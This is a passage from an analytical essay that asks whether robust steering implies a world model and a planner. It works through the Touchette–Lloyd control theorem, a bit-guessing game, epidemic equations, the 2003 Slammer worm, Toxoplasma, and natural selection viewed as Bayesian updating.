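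### Is it fair to require actions that fit the situation?

The commenter who raised the second objection compared the bomb to a person overcoming a few ants. A bomb works reliably because almost nothing can withstand that much energy. The commenter suggested that the theorem should cover only systems whose actions are specific to the starting situation, which would exclude bombs and presumably canneries.

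It is reasonable to be suspicious of a condition that someone proposes just after seeing a counterexample. But Wentworth said in the same discussion that a counterexample might show him that his description of the problem was incomplete, rather than that the claim was basically false.

This condition is also justified without reference to bombs, because it makes explicit something that the informal argument for the conjecture already assumed. That argument is about systems that have to work out their responses, and a system has nothing to work out if a single response is right every time.

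The drawback of requiring actions to fit the situation is that this assumes part of the conclusion. Such actions must carry information about the situation, so the requirement limits the conjecture to policies that observe. Nobody could then use the conjecture to show that steering requires observation. Much would still be left to prove, because a thermostat's actions fit the situation even though it has neither a world model nor a planner.

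### Energy in place of information

Another reader of Wentworth's post took the bomb as a sign that a system can optimise only if it has enough energy to control whatever it acts on. A bomb meets this requirement literally. The reader thought the idea might extend to "Dutch disease", in which a country's booming oil or gas exports raise the value of its currency and damage its other industries.

A later post, *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, complains more broadly that the usual picture of an agent includes information going in and out but omits energy. The post argues that the amount of information in something is a poor guide to how much it matters. For example, a video of sliding cubes may contain more information about scratches and lighting than about how the cubes move, even though a scratch involves only a tiny part of a cube's mass. One commenter replied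 that most energy doesn't matter either, because the heat in the oceans is enormous but almost entirely unusable. Agents need energy in a usable, low-entropy form, and he thought they learn to notice it very quickly. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how much energy is enough to control something.

Energy can replace information when one action is right for every starting state. A padlock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes, so opening it normally takes about 13 bits of information. A bolt-cutter opens it without any of that information, but this works only because we don't mind damaging the padlock. If we want it open and undamaged, we need the code or enough time to try every code. Similarly, no amount of explosive can replace the information needed to get ten guests to a restaurant.

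Touchette and Lloyd show that if a controller removes entropy from a system without observing it, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much. The cannery, for example, gives off a lot of waste heat.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

We could work out the most that any blind process could achieve and credit a system only for what it does beyond that, instead of excluding blind processes. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's main theorem does this for entropy.

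The theorem covers a single action. The surroundings start in state $X$, the controller takes action $A$, and the surroundings end up in state $Y$. The theorem states that

$$H(X) - H(Y) \le B + I(X;A)$$

The left-hand side is the entropy the controller removes. $I(X;A)$ is the number of bits the controller's action carries about the starting state, which is zero for a blind policy. $B$ is the most entropy any blind policy could remove, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the surroundings therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the blind limit.

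Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a throttle and a hand brake as examples of blind control. Earplugs are also blind, since they reduce noise without responding to any particular sound, so whatever they achieve comes under $B$. Noise-cancelling headphones need information about the incoming sound, which they pick up with microphones and cancel by playing an inverted copy. If the microphones fail, the headphones work no better than earplugs.

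The proof starts by sorting the occasions according to which action the controller took. Among the occasions on which it took a particular action $a$, it behaved exactly like a blind controller that always takes $a$. It can't have removed more than $B$ bits from the entropy that remained in the starting state once we know the action was $a$. Averaging over all the actions gives

$$H(X \mid A) - H(Y \mid A) \le B$$

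Knowing the action can't make the final state less predictable on average, so $H(Y)$ is at least $H(Y \mid A)$. Replacing $H(Y \mid A)$ with $H(Y)$ therefore gives $H(X \mid A) - H(Y) \le B$. Adding $I(X;A)$, which equals $H(X) - H(X \mid A)$, to both sides gives the theorem.

### Guessing a five-bit string

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem for people working on the agent-like structure problem, applies it to a guessing game. A computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The player enters her own string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

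If she can't see any of the computer's string, her best option is to enter anything except 00000, such as 11111. One time in 32 her entry will match the computer's string, and the output will be 00000 instead of 11111. So overall, 00000 has a probability of 2/32, 11111 never occurs, and the other 30 strings still have a probability of 1/32 each. The entropy of the output falls from 5 bits to about 4.94.

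A player who can see the first digit copies it and guesses that the rest are ones. This makes her right twice as often. The table shows the results as she sees more digits and uses the same method.

| Digits seen | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Information the theorem guarantees (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
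| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column is the entropy removed minus the blind limit $B$, or zero if that would be negative. $B$ is 1 bit, the most a blind player can remove across all starting distributions. In the first row, where all the strings are equally likely, she removes only 0.06 bits. But if the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, the starting entropy is 1 bit, and a blind player who enters 11111 gets 00000 every time, which removes the whole bit. No starting distribution lets her remove more, because a fixed guess only merges two strings into one.

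Using 0.06 as the blind limit would give a false theorem. Suppose a player who sees the whole string copies it, except when it is 00000, in which case she enters one of the other strings at random. The output is still always 00000, so she has removed all 5 bits. But her guess carries only about 4.80 bits about the computer's string, because any guess she enters could mean that the string was 00000. A blind limit of 0.06 would imply that her guess must carry at least 4.94 bits. The true limit implies that it must carry at least 4 bits, which is correct.

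With the right value of $B$, we can't use the theorem to distinguish a player who sees three digits from one who sees nothing. We can learn more if the computer picks only strings that end in 1. A player who sees the first four digits is then right every time. She removes all 4 bits of starting entropy, and the theorem guarantees that she has at least 3 bits of information, compared with 1.17 before.

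### When the surroundings create disorder

The theorem is also more informative when mistakes make things worse. *Proof Explained* changes the game so that after a wrong guess, the computer outputs a random string other than 00000. A blind player then can't reduce the entropy, whatever the starting distribution, so $B$ is zero. If the computer again picks only strings ending in 1, the player who sees four digits still removes 4 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that she has at least 4 bits of information, which is exactly how much she has.

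In a chaotic system, $B$ can even be negative. Touchette and Lloyd tested the theorem on the logistic map, a simple formula that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

When $r$ is 3.7825, $x$ varies unpredictably, and the gap between two nearby values grows by an average factor of about 1.5 at each step. This adds roughly 0.6 bits of uncertainty per step, which accumulates if the controller cannot observe $x$. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller that measures $x$ when it is near a target of about 0.7355 and adjusts $r$ in proportion to the error. The theorem implies that to keep $x$ within a given range, the controller must measure it at least 1.5 times more finely than that range.

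They ran about 10,000 trajectories from different starting points. The controller never held $x$ more tightly than the theorem allows. It came close to the limit when its sensor rounded $x$ to the nearest grid point, and did noticeably worse when the sensor added random noise. When they switched the controller off, $x$ immediately started wandering again.

This somewhat supports the second objection without relying on a special rule about bombs. A blind process can't hold a target for long in surroundings that keep creating disorder. The bomb avoids this problem by acting once on something that doesn't recover, and the cannery does so by acting once on food that a tin then protects.

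### A fairer comparison

The blind limit counts any orderly outcome, including ones nobody wanted. Suppose the host's ten guests would otherwise be spread at random over five places, which is about 23 bits of entropy. She could email them all to stay at home. If they all did, she would have removed all of that entropy without any information about where they were. $B$ is therefore at least as large as the entropy removed by getting everyone to the restaurant, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a host who does that has any information. For the same reason, adding a bomb to the available actions can prevent the theorem from showing that a controller has information, even if the controller never sets the bomb off.

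*Do-Divergence* gives a related bound that makes a fairer comparison. The paper is about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast and slow gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. The bound compares the demon with a blind one that takes each action as often as the real one does, but without looking at the molecules. The divergence between their outcomes can't be greater than the information that the real demon's actions carry about what it observes.

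If the host sent the messages she wrote for one party on the evening of another, the flights and restaurants would be wrong, and perhaps one party in a thousand would come together by luck. If her real messages almost always succeed, they must carry at least 10 bits of information about the circumstances. A bomb that does the same thing every time would do no worse if its actions were swapped between occasions, so for it the bound is zero bits. This comparison measures how much a system gains from actions specific to the situation, which the commenter wanted to require.

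### Seeing is less than modelling

These results show that a system needs information about its surroundings to steer better than a blind process can. Having that information is only the weakest sense in which a system "contains a model".

Having information doesn't guarantee good steering either. A player who sees the whole string and enters the opposite of every digit has 5 bits of information, but she never matches the string and removes no entropy. To do well, she also has to act in a way that suits the rules of the game. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models those rules as well as the current state. Another stated goal is to extend the result to cases in which the policy has to remember earlier states.

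Even a policy that fits the rules perfectly can be very simple. The controller for the logistic map multiplies the error by a fixed number. The best player in the guessing game copies the string in front of her. Neither predicts the results of different actions or searches for a plan, so we can't use the theorem to infer a planner from successful steering.

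## Pathogens and self-spreading exploits

A virus or a computer worm can keep causing effects for weeks, on the other side of the world from where it started, whereas a bomb acts at one moment and within a short radius. Yet a virus or worm is simpler than a thermostat in one respect, because nothing in it measures how close it is to any target.

Flint gave two examples under Wentworth's post, a virus that makes a population cough and a computer that attacks other computers after 24 hours. He presented the computer as a generalisation of the virus. To an onlooker, the computer seems to carry out the takeover, although it has no world model or planning routine, and Flint could be asleep when it happens.

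Flint doesn't specify whether the captured computers go on to attack others. If they do, the attack spreads as a virus does, by using its hosts to make copies. A virus can't build more viruses itself, so it depends on the cell it enters to read its genes and assemble the new particles. A captured computer likewise supplies the processor, memory and network connection. Somebody had to write the attack, and evolution had to produce the virus, but neither program changes as it spreads.

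### How many people catch it

Epidemiologists describe a pathogen by its reproduction number, $R$, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. We can estimate how large an outbreak will get from this number alone. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation for a large population that mixes at random.

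Let $A$ be the share of the population that catches the disease before the outbreak ends. In a population of $N$, that makes $AN$ infected people, who between them pass the virus on $RAN$ times. These transmissions land on people at random, so each person receives $RA$ of them on average, and the chance of receiving none is $e^{-RA}$. The people who receive none are the ones who escape, so

$$A = 1 - e^{-RA}$$

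We can solve this by guessing $A$, working out the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. For $R = 2$, a first guess of 1 gives 0.865, then 0.823, then 0.807, and the sequence settles at about 0.797, so the virus infects about 80% of the population. For $R = 3$, it infects about 94%. If $R$ is 1 or less, the only solution is zero and there is no epidemic.

The final share infected depends only on the average number of people each case infects. It is the same whether everyone infects exactly two others or a few people infect dozens and most infect nobody. In a city of half a million, the model puts the final share within about half a percentage point of 80% nearly every time, provided that the outbreak gets going. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution and $R$ is 2, a single case fails to start an outbreak about one time in five, and ten separate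 arrivals would all fail less than once in a million. As with the rubble, the outcome is predictable only in coarse terms, since nobody can predict which people will escape infection.

"Coughing" isn't quite the right name for the outcome, however. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, also calculate the largest share of the population that is infected at any one time. They use the simplest standard model, in which people mix evenly, become infectious at once and stay immune after they recover. The peak is

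$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}$$

which is about 15% for $R = 2$ and 30% for $R = 3$. So the virus never has the whole city coughing together. What it reliably brings about is that most people have had the disease. By then it has also removed the conditions for its own spread. With $R = 2$ and 80% of people immune, each new case infects only about 0.4 others. If a doctor cures somebody's cough early, nothing about the virus brings the cough back, whereas a thermostat would reheat a room that somebody had cooled.

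### The Slammer worm

The best-documented computer case is Slammer, also called Sapphire, which began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It infected machines running certain Microsoft database software. The whole program was 376 bytes, about the length of sixty English words.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the worm's progress from traffic that reached monitored parts of the internet. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, the worm would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in a little over 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. It slowed down after about three minutes because the copies were using up the network capacity they all needed, but it still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The monitors recorded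 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour, and the true number was probably higher. About 43% were in the United States and 12% in South Korea. The worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

Each copy picked addresses at random and sent itself to them without waiting for a reply. It had no list of vulnerable machines and kept no record of its failures. With about 4.3 billion possible addresses, a random guess would find one of 75,000 vulnerable machines roughly once in 57,000 tries. But the average copy made about 4,000 tries a second in the early stages, so it would have found one about every 14 seconds. This is trial and error, and each failed try used almost no resources.

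The programmer had made mistakes in the code that picked addresses, so each copy of the worm cycled through a limited list and would never try large parts of the internet. Moore and colleagues explain that this hardly mattered, because different copies started in different places and together covered the whole internet. Nothing in the worm detected or corrected the fault.

Each copy of the worm was blind in the sense used for the guessing game, but the copies together held some information about their surroundings. A copy could exist only where there had been a vulnerable machine, so a map of the infections would also have been a map of the vulnerable machines. The worm never used this information to predict anything or to choose between plans.

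### 3,008 bits and 75,000 machines

Slammer seems at first to break the rule that a system can't exert more bits of optimisation far away than it does on its direct outputs. If we treat its 376 bytes as the output and compare them with random bytes, the limit is 376 × 8, or 3,008 bits. If each of 75,000 machines would otherwise have had an even chance of being infected, independently of the others, infecting all of them would take 75,000 bits, about 25 times the limit. If each had a chance of one in a thousand, it would take nearly 750,000 bits.

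The mistake is to assume independence. The example of the host in Leeds shows this on a smaller scale. Getting all ten guests into the right one of five places takes about 23 bits if they move independently, but only about 2.3 bits if they are all on one coach, because the group as a whole can then be in only five places.

The vulnerable machines are on the same coach because they share a flaw and a network. Imagine that the first machine sends out 376 random bytes. Almost always, nothing happens. But once in $2^{3008}$ times the bytes happen to be Slammer, and then nearly all the other machines end up infected too. The reference probability of a mass infection is therefore at least about

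$$\frac{1}{2^{3008}}$$

which is absurdly small, but vastly larger than the $1/2^{75000}$ that we get by treating the machines as independent. Releasing the worm raises this probability almost to 1, so the score can't be much above 3,008 bits. Nearly all of those bits go into the first infection. Once we know that the first machine is running Slammer, the reference distribution already makes the other infections likely, so they add almost nothing.

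The true score is lower, because many other programs of the same length would have infected the same machines. It is lower still if the reference is the actual world on that Saturday without Slammer. The flaw had been public for about six months, and somebody else might have released a similar worm. If the chance of that on any given day was one in 10,000, Slammer scores about 13 bits. The host in the dinner example needs more than that to bring nine guests to dinner.

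This calculation strictly limits what the author of such a program can choose. Suppose an attacker wants a particular pattern of machines switched on and off. There are $2^{75000}$ such patterns but only $2^{3008}$ programs of 376 bytes, so for nearly every pattern, no program of that length can reliably produce it. A worm that short can infect nearly all the machines only because the network reaches that state by itself once the worm is released. In general, a short self-copying program can produce only outcomes that its surroundings make likely once it is released.

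Excluding the worm for this reason would also exclude the host's emails, which work only because airlines sell seats and restaurants take bookings. The host could get a different restaurant by sending a different email, while Slammer could produce only one result, but the conjecture's premise doesn't require that flexibility.

Copying can't add bits, but it is very good at preventing their loss. Most of what happens on a computer in Leeds leaves no trace in Seoul, but a worm can travel between them intact because every infected machine passes on an exact copy. Disconnecting one machine leaves thousands of others running. Copies with serious errors usually can't spread, so errors don't accumulate as they would in a message whispered from person to person.

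### A parasite that may do something narrower

*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, may have a more specific effect than infecting everything that can be infected. It can live in almost any warm-blooded animal, but it reproduces sexually only in the gut of a cat, so a parasite in a rat's brain benefits if a cat eats the rat.

Rats normally avoid places that smell of cats. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (2000), in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*, reported that infection weakens this aversion and turns it into attraction in some rats. They considered the change selective, which suggested that the parasite alters the brain subtly. Further evidence that it is selective comes from *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011), according to which infected rats respond normally to the smell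 of other predators. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that mice lose their aversion to cat urine after infection with any of the parasite's three main lineages, even after their bodies have cleared most of the parasites.

The main doubt is whether the effect is specific to cats. In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) first put infected mice in a box with bobcat urine at one end, and the mice were clearly drawn to it. But when offered a choice of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and their own smell, the infected mice showed no special interest in the bobcat, and they spent more time near the fox and guinea pig smells than healthy mice did. They were also readier to approach an anaesthetised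 rat, which is a predator of mice, and they calmly investigated an experimenter's hand. Mice with more brain cysts tended to behave more abnormally, and those infected with strains that produced few cysts behaved much like healthy ones. Boillat and colleagues concluded that brain inflammation makes the mice less cautious in general.

Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, argue that mice are poor test animals because the infection often makes them seriously ill. They tested 85 rats, 24 of them uninfected. Infected rats spent a larger share of their time in the area that smelled of cat. Uninfected rats hurried through that area, but rats with the ordinary parasite moved no faster there than elsewhere. Among rats given genetically modified parasites, the effect grew with the amount of an enzyme that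 helps make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The only other smells were rabbit, water and the rat's own, so the experiment can't show whether the infected rats had also lost their fear of other predators, such as foxes.

Both sides may be right about the animals they studied. Tong, Pavey and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* (2021) and attributed much of the disagreement to differences between hosts and strains. Mild strains in rats tend to produce specific effects, while virulent strains in inbred mice produce sickness and broad changes in behaviour. They also point out that nobody knows whether cats eat more infected rodents than healthy ones. This is the most important gap for the conjecture, because the supposed target region is "inside a cat" and the experiments show only that infected rodents behave differently around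 certain smells.

Even if the effect is real, the parasite needs very little information. The rat's brain already detects cats and guides the rat away from them, so a small change to that response might be enough. Influenza also relies on its host's brain when it travels to Lisbon inside a passenger who has planned a holiday. Both cases may well involve a world model and a planner, but these belong to the host. A defender of the view that steering requires a world model or a planner could count the parasite and the rat as one system. That system would contain whatever planner the rat has, but the planner would be working to keep the rat alive, not to bring it to a cat.

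### Whether copying counts as acting at a distance

One could object that a virus never acts at a distance, because its copies travel to the target and all the steering happens locally. For example, the particle that infects a tram driver in Lisbon has to touch one of his cells.

The same is true of the host, who touches only her keyboard. Any influence on a distant place must pass through a series of local steps. Flint made a similar point about animal species that spread to new places when he suggested viewing the individual organisms as "kind of messages or missiles". By Wentworth's measure, the virus still acts far away, because many layers of other variables lie between the first infected person in Leeds and a tram driver who falls ill three weeks later.

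The objection works only if we count every copy of a virus as part of the system, so that the system is always in contact with whatever it is changing. We could draw the boundary that way, but then the host's emails would seem to be parts of the host, and she would never act at a distance either. It seems fairer to treat the first copy as the system and its descendants as effects, in which case copying does count as steering at a distance.

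As the objection points out, copying works without a model because a self-copying program only has to deal with what it can reach directly, unlike the party's host, who can't see the restaurant from Leeds. Each new victim poses the same small problem as the last, so the same response works each time, as with the river running downhill.

It also means the program can't cross a gap in the chain. If nobody visits a remote island during the outbreak, the virus doesn't get there, whereas a person who wanted to reach the island could hire a boat.

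### Patches and vaccines

The commenter Adam Jermyn objected that Flint's computer steers the world only until somebody patches the flaw, whereas an agent with a world model and a planner could look for another. He thought the same was true of the pathogen, because immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines.

The epidemic equation shows how much difference this makes. With $R = 3$ and nobody immune, the virus infects 94% of the population. If people reduce transmission by a third from the start, it still infects 80%. But if half the population is already immune, Gog and Hollingsworth's model gives a total of only about 29%, and if two-thirds are immune the outbreak never takes off. The general threshold, which *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* derives for a more detailed model, is an immune share of

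$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

A virus that reliably spreads through one city could fail completely in another that looks identical to a visitor, because clinics there vaccinated residents the year before.

Smallpox is the most extreme example. It had spread among people for centuries when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. Vaccinators looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This blocked the virus's usual way of reaching new people, and it had no other. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

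Slammer is a reply to Jermyn's objection because it shows that a fixed program can finish its work before an available defence is in place. Microsoft had released a patch about six months before the worm appeared, but at least 75,000 machines were still vulnerable. Many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it spread too fast for any human response.

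A second reply is that human planners also lose to stronger opponents. The Portuguese police could stop the party in Lisbon if they were determined to. Smallpox lost to a campaign backed by governments all over the world, which hardly any human plan would survive. It had already withstood centuries of quarantine and inoculation organised by people who had world models. If we graded robustness only by the strength of the opposition a system has withstood, smallpox would rank above almost every planner. So its eventual defeat by a vaccine doesn't show that it wasn't steering robustly.

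People fighting smallpox had to change their approach very little, which does count against the virus. The police would have to keep responding to what the host did. If they closed the restaurant, she could move the party to a friend's flat, and if they watched the airport, her guests could come by train from Madrid. The basic method that Edward Jenner tested in 1796 was still working against smallpox in 1977.

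Having many copies makes self-copying programs robust, but only to disturbances that affect the copies separately. Suppose 100 infected travellers set out for Lisbon and each has a 90% chance of being turned back. If their chances are independent, at least one gets through about 99.997% of the time, whatever turns the others back. Strikes, storms and cancelled flights are disturbances of this kind, and the virus can spread despite them without representing flights at all. But if one vaccine protects everybody the travellers might meet, 10,000 travellers will spread the virus no better than 100.

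Whether Flint's two cases satisfy the conjecture's premise depends on the period considered, which the conjecture doesn't specify. Over ten minutes, or a few weeks, they steer robustly by most reasonable standards, since few disturbances in that time are likely to affect every copy. Over decades they don't, because somebody eventually finds the shared weakness. To exclude these cases, a defender of the conjecture would have to require that steering survive new kinds of disturbance for long enough that somebody can devise one against it, which is uncomfortably close to requiring an opponent.

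### When the program changes

Some pathogens can evade a vaccine. Influenza viruses change so much that manufacturers regularly have to update the vaccine, and these changes superficially look a lot like finding another route when one is blocked.

No single virus particle finds it, though. Copying errors produce slightly different viruses, most of which spread no better than the original, but those that people's antibodies happen to miss leave more descendants. Jermyn answered that a pathogen that evolves is no longer a separate example, because it starts to resemble Flint's case of an animal species under natural selection.

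Anyone who offers influenza as a counterexample has to say whether the system is a single strain or the whole lineage. A single strain is simple, but the right antibodies can stop it, while the lineage keeps coming back but is much harder to specify. A critic therefore can't credit one system with both the simplicity of a fixed strain and the resilience of an evolving lineage. This distinction doesn't save the conjecture, though, because an evolving population of viruses has no obvious planner either.

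## Natural selection

The last of Flint's examples, a species under natural selection, is the hardest for the conjecture because the species can change until a defence against it no longer works, whereas a fixed virus stops spreading once people find the right defence. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Flint called a species that spreads and alters the places it colonises a "pretty robust, though slow form of remote control".

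Rabbits did roughly this in Australia. A settler released about two dozen of them in Victoria in 1859, and their descendants spread across much of the continent, eating so much of the vegetation that soil blew away. In 1950, government scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits that caught it. Some of the survivors had a little inherited resistance and passed it on, and within about a decade the virus was killing a much smaller share. (Milder strains of the virus had also spread, which helped the rabbits.)

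People chose the myxoma virus because it killed rabbits, yet the rabbit population recovered without any rabbit planning a response. The objection that one defence was enough to stop smallpox is therefore much weaker here.

This robustness is limited because the right variant has to exist before the population dies out. If one rabbit in 100,000 is resistant, a population of ten million contains about a hundred resistant rabbits, but a population of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing any. Most species that ever lived are extinct, though human planners often fail too.

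It is harder to say what the system is. Flint counted the generations that evolved before the species spread as the system, and the animals that set out as its messages. That doesn't fit the rabbits, whose resistance evolved after they arrived. If we count the whole lineage as the system, including later generations, it always touches whatever it changes, so it acts at a distance in time but not in space. A century separates the rabbits of 1859 from the Australia of 1959, and Wentworth is willing to count a bacterium's own future as far away.

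### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The rabbits spread only once, so we can't tell whether selection leads to a small target region or just to one of many possible results. To find out, we would have to start several identical populations in identical surroundings and see how much they diverged.

The microbiologist Richard Lenski has been running an evolution experiment since 1988. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain and kept each in its own flask of sugary broth. Every day, his team moves a hundredth of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. That takes about 6.6 generations, since $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$. The team regularly freezes samples so it can later revive the bacteria and compare them with their descendants. In a talk on the experiment, Lenski (2017) reported a total of more than 67,000 generations.

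According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, the twelve populations tend to evolve in the same direction, often through changes to the same genes, and their cells have become plumper for reasons nobody understands.

The broth contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, because it follows a 1950 recipe that had a different purpose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it can't get the citrate into the cell. But one population had begun to use it after about 31,000 generations, and by 33,000 generations that population had grown several times larger (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008, *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*). None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by 70,000 generations (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020, *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia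 coli*).

The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria and letting them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among nine trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to produce them. So this population's history had made the change more likely, although it was still very rare.

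Biologists have long argued about which of these patterns is typical. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, emphasises convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. He cites the rotating tail that many microbes swim with, which evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another large group of single-celled organisms. Stephen Jay Gould thought that changing an early step would usually change the result. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* gives a possible reason, which is that a mutation may help only if certain earlier ones are present. If every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, their order wouldn't matter.

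Evolution can be both repeatable and dependent on history in the same bacteria. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports extreme similarity between populations and frequent dependence on history. Some mutations help only after an earlier mutation has occurred. If the earlier mutation is nearly certain, and the later one is very likely to follow it, then the later one is also very likely overall.

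The answer also depends on how detailed a description of the outcome we use. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, the viruses' history affected which genes changed but not the resulting traits. Similarly, the bomb's overall effect was predictable, but the effect on individual bricks was not. If the description is "grows faster in this broth than its ancestor", natural selection reaches a small target region very reliably, and we can specify that region in advance from the contents of the broth. It is much less reliable if the description includes which foods the bacteria can use. Selection therefore seems to meet this part of the premise, at least for coarse descriptions.

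### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

If selection steers, the next thing to settle is whether it has a world model. The best formal argument that it does comes from an equation for how the make-up of a population changes. Suppose a share $x_i$ of the population belongs to type $i$, and each member of that type leaves $w_i$ offspring on average. If the average over the whole population is $\bar{w}$, the type's share in the next generation is

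$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H_i$ after some evidence $E$, is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

The two have the same form, as Harper (2009) showed in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*.

| In the population | In Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| a type's share before selection | the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence |
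| the type's fitness | how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence |
| average fitness | how probable the evidence is overall |
| the type's share after selection | the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence |

Suppose 1% of a population carries a variant that leaves 10% more offspring than the ordinary type. There is one carrier for every 99 others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. For the variant to make up 99% of the population, the ratio has to become 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times larger. The number of generations this takes is

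$$\frac{\ln 9801}{\ln 1.1} \approx 96.4$$

so the variant reaches 99% after about 96 generations.

The same calculation applies to a detective who thinks there is a 1% chance that the butler did it. If she finds 96 independent clues, each 1.1 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, she will be about 99% sure that he did it.

Harper describes the population as obtaining information about its environment. He measures the gain by the KL divergence between the new shares and the old ones, which is also Wentworth's measure of steering. If the variant goes from 1% to 99% of the population, the gain is about 6.5 bits. If it would have stayed at 1% without selection, selection has also exerted about 6.5 bits of optimisation. Harper also proves that when a population is already close to a mixture of types that mutants can't invade, selection keeps moving it closer.

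This match doesn't mean that the population reasons like the detective. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found it independently and described it in the opposite direction, with Bayesian updating as "an extra simple case" of the replicator equation. The equation applies to anything that grows in proportion to its size. Suppose a family has £1 in one savings account and £99 in another, and each year the first balance is multiplied by a factor 1.1 times as large as the second's. After 96 years, about 99% of the money will be in the first account, without any learning or reasoning by the accounts.

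Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, adds that the match is exact only in an infinitely large population without mutations. In a real population, chance also changes the shares, and mutation makes some offspring a different type from their parents. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that with mutation included, the equations resemble those for tracking a hidden quantity that changes over time, which is still a kind of inference but involves more than Bayes' rule.

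### What a genome records

A population's genes might contain a model even if the population isn't reasoning. *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt et al., 2025) equates a type's fitness with the probability that the type assigns to the environment. On this view, each type is a kind of prediction. A hare's white winter coat, for example, amounts to a prediction of snow. If snow comes, foxes catch fewer white hares than brown ones, and the white hares' share of the population grows.

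The biologist Richard Dawkins compares an individual animal's genome to a book about the worlds in which its ancestors survived. A zoologist who found an unknown mammal with webbed feet and thick fur could infer that its ancestors swam in cold water, and in principle could infer the same from its DNA.

Adam Jermyn made a similar point in a comment on Wentworth's post, writing that natural selection "kind of" has a world model, because organisms' DNA is adapted to the world. He thought the claim needed so many caveats that "world model" might be the wrong concept, and Flint agreed.

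The genome seems to be a model in the two weaker senses. It carries information about the surroundings, and someone else can recover a description of them from it, as a passenger could draw a street map from a taxi driver's memorised routes. But Wentworth requires a part of the system that can be queried, and a planner would mostly need to query it about things nobody has tried. The hare's genome reflects that white coats worked in past winters, but it contains no estimate of how a grey coat would do or of what will happen if the snow stops coming.

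Natural selection can test a new variant only after a lineage has produced it. Iacovacci compares each mutation to a medical trial with one patient. The mutated offspring receives the treatment, and its parent, which is otherwise genetically identical in an asexual species, serves as the control. If the offspring reproduces more successfully than the parent, the mutation tends to spread. This is a good way to discover what a mutation does, but the result comes only after the animal has lived with it. The comparison therefore supports the view that selection learns from experiments, but makes it less plausible that selection has a model that predicts a mutation's effects beforehand.

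### Evolution as learning

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that principles from learning theory apply to evolution. These principles explain how a system that improves in small steps can use past experience to guide its future behaviour, so in their view evolution does more than keep a list of what has worked. They believe this could help explain why some lineages are better than others at producing useful variants, an ability biologists call evolvability.

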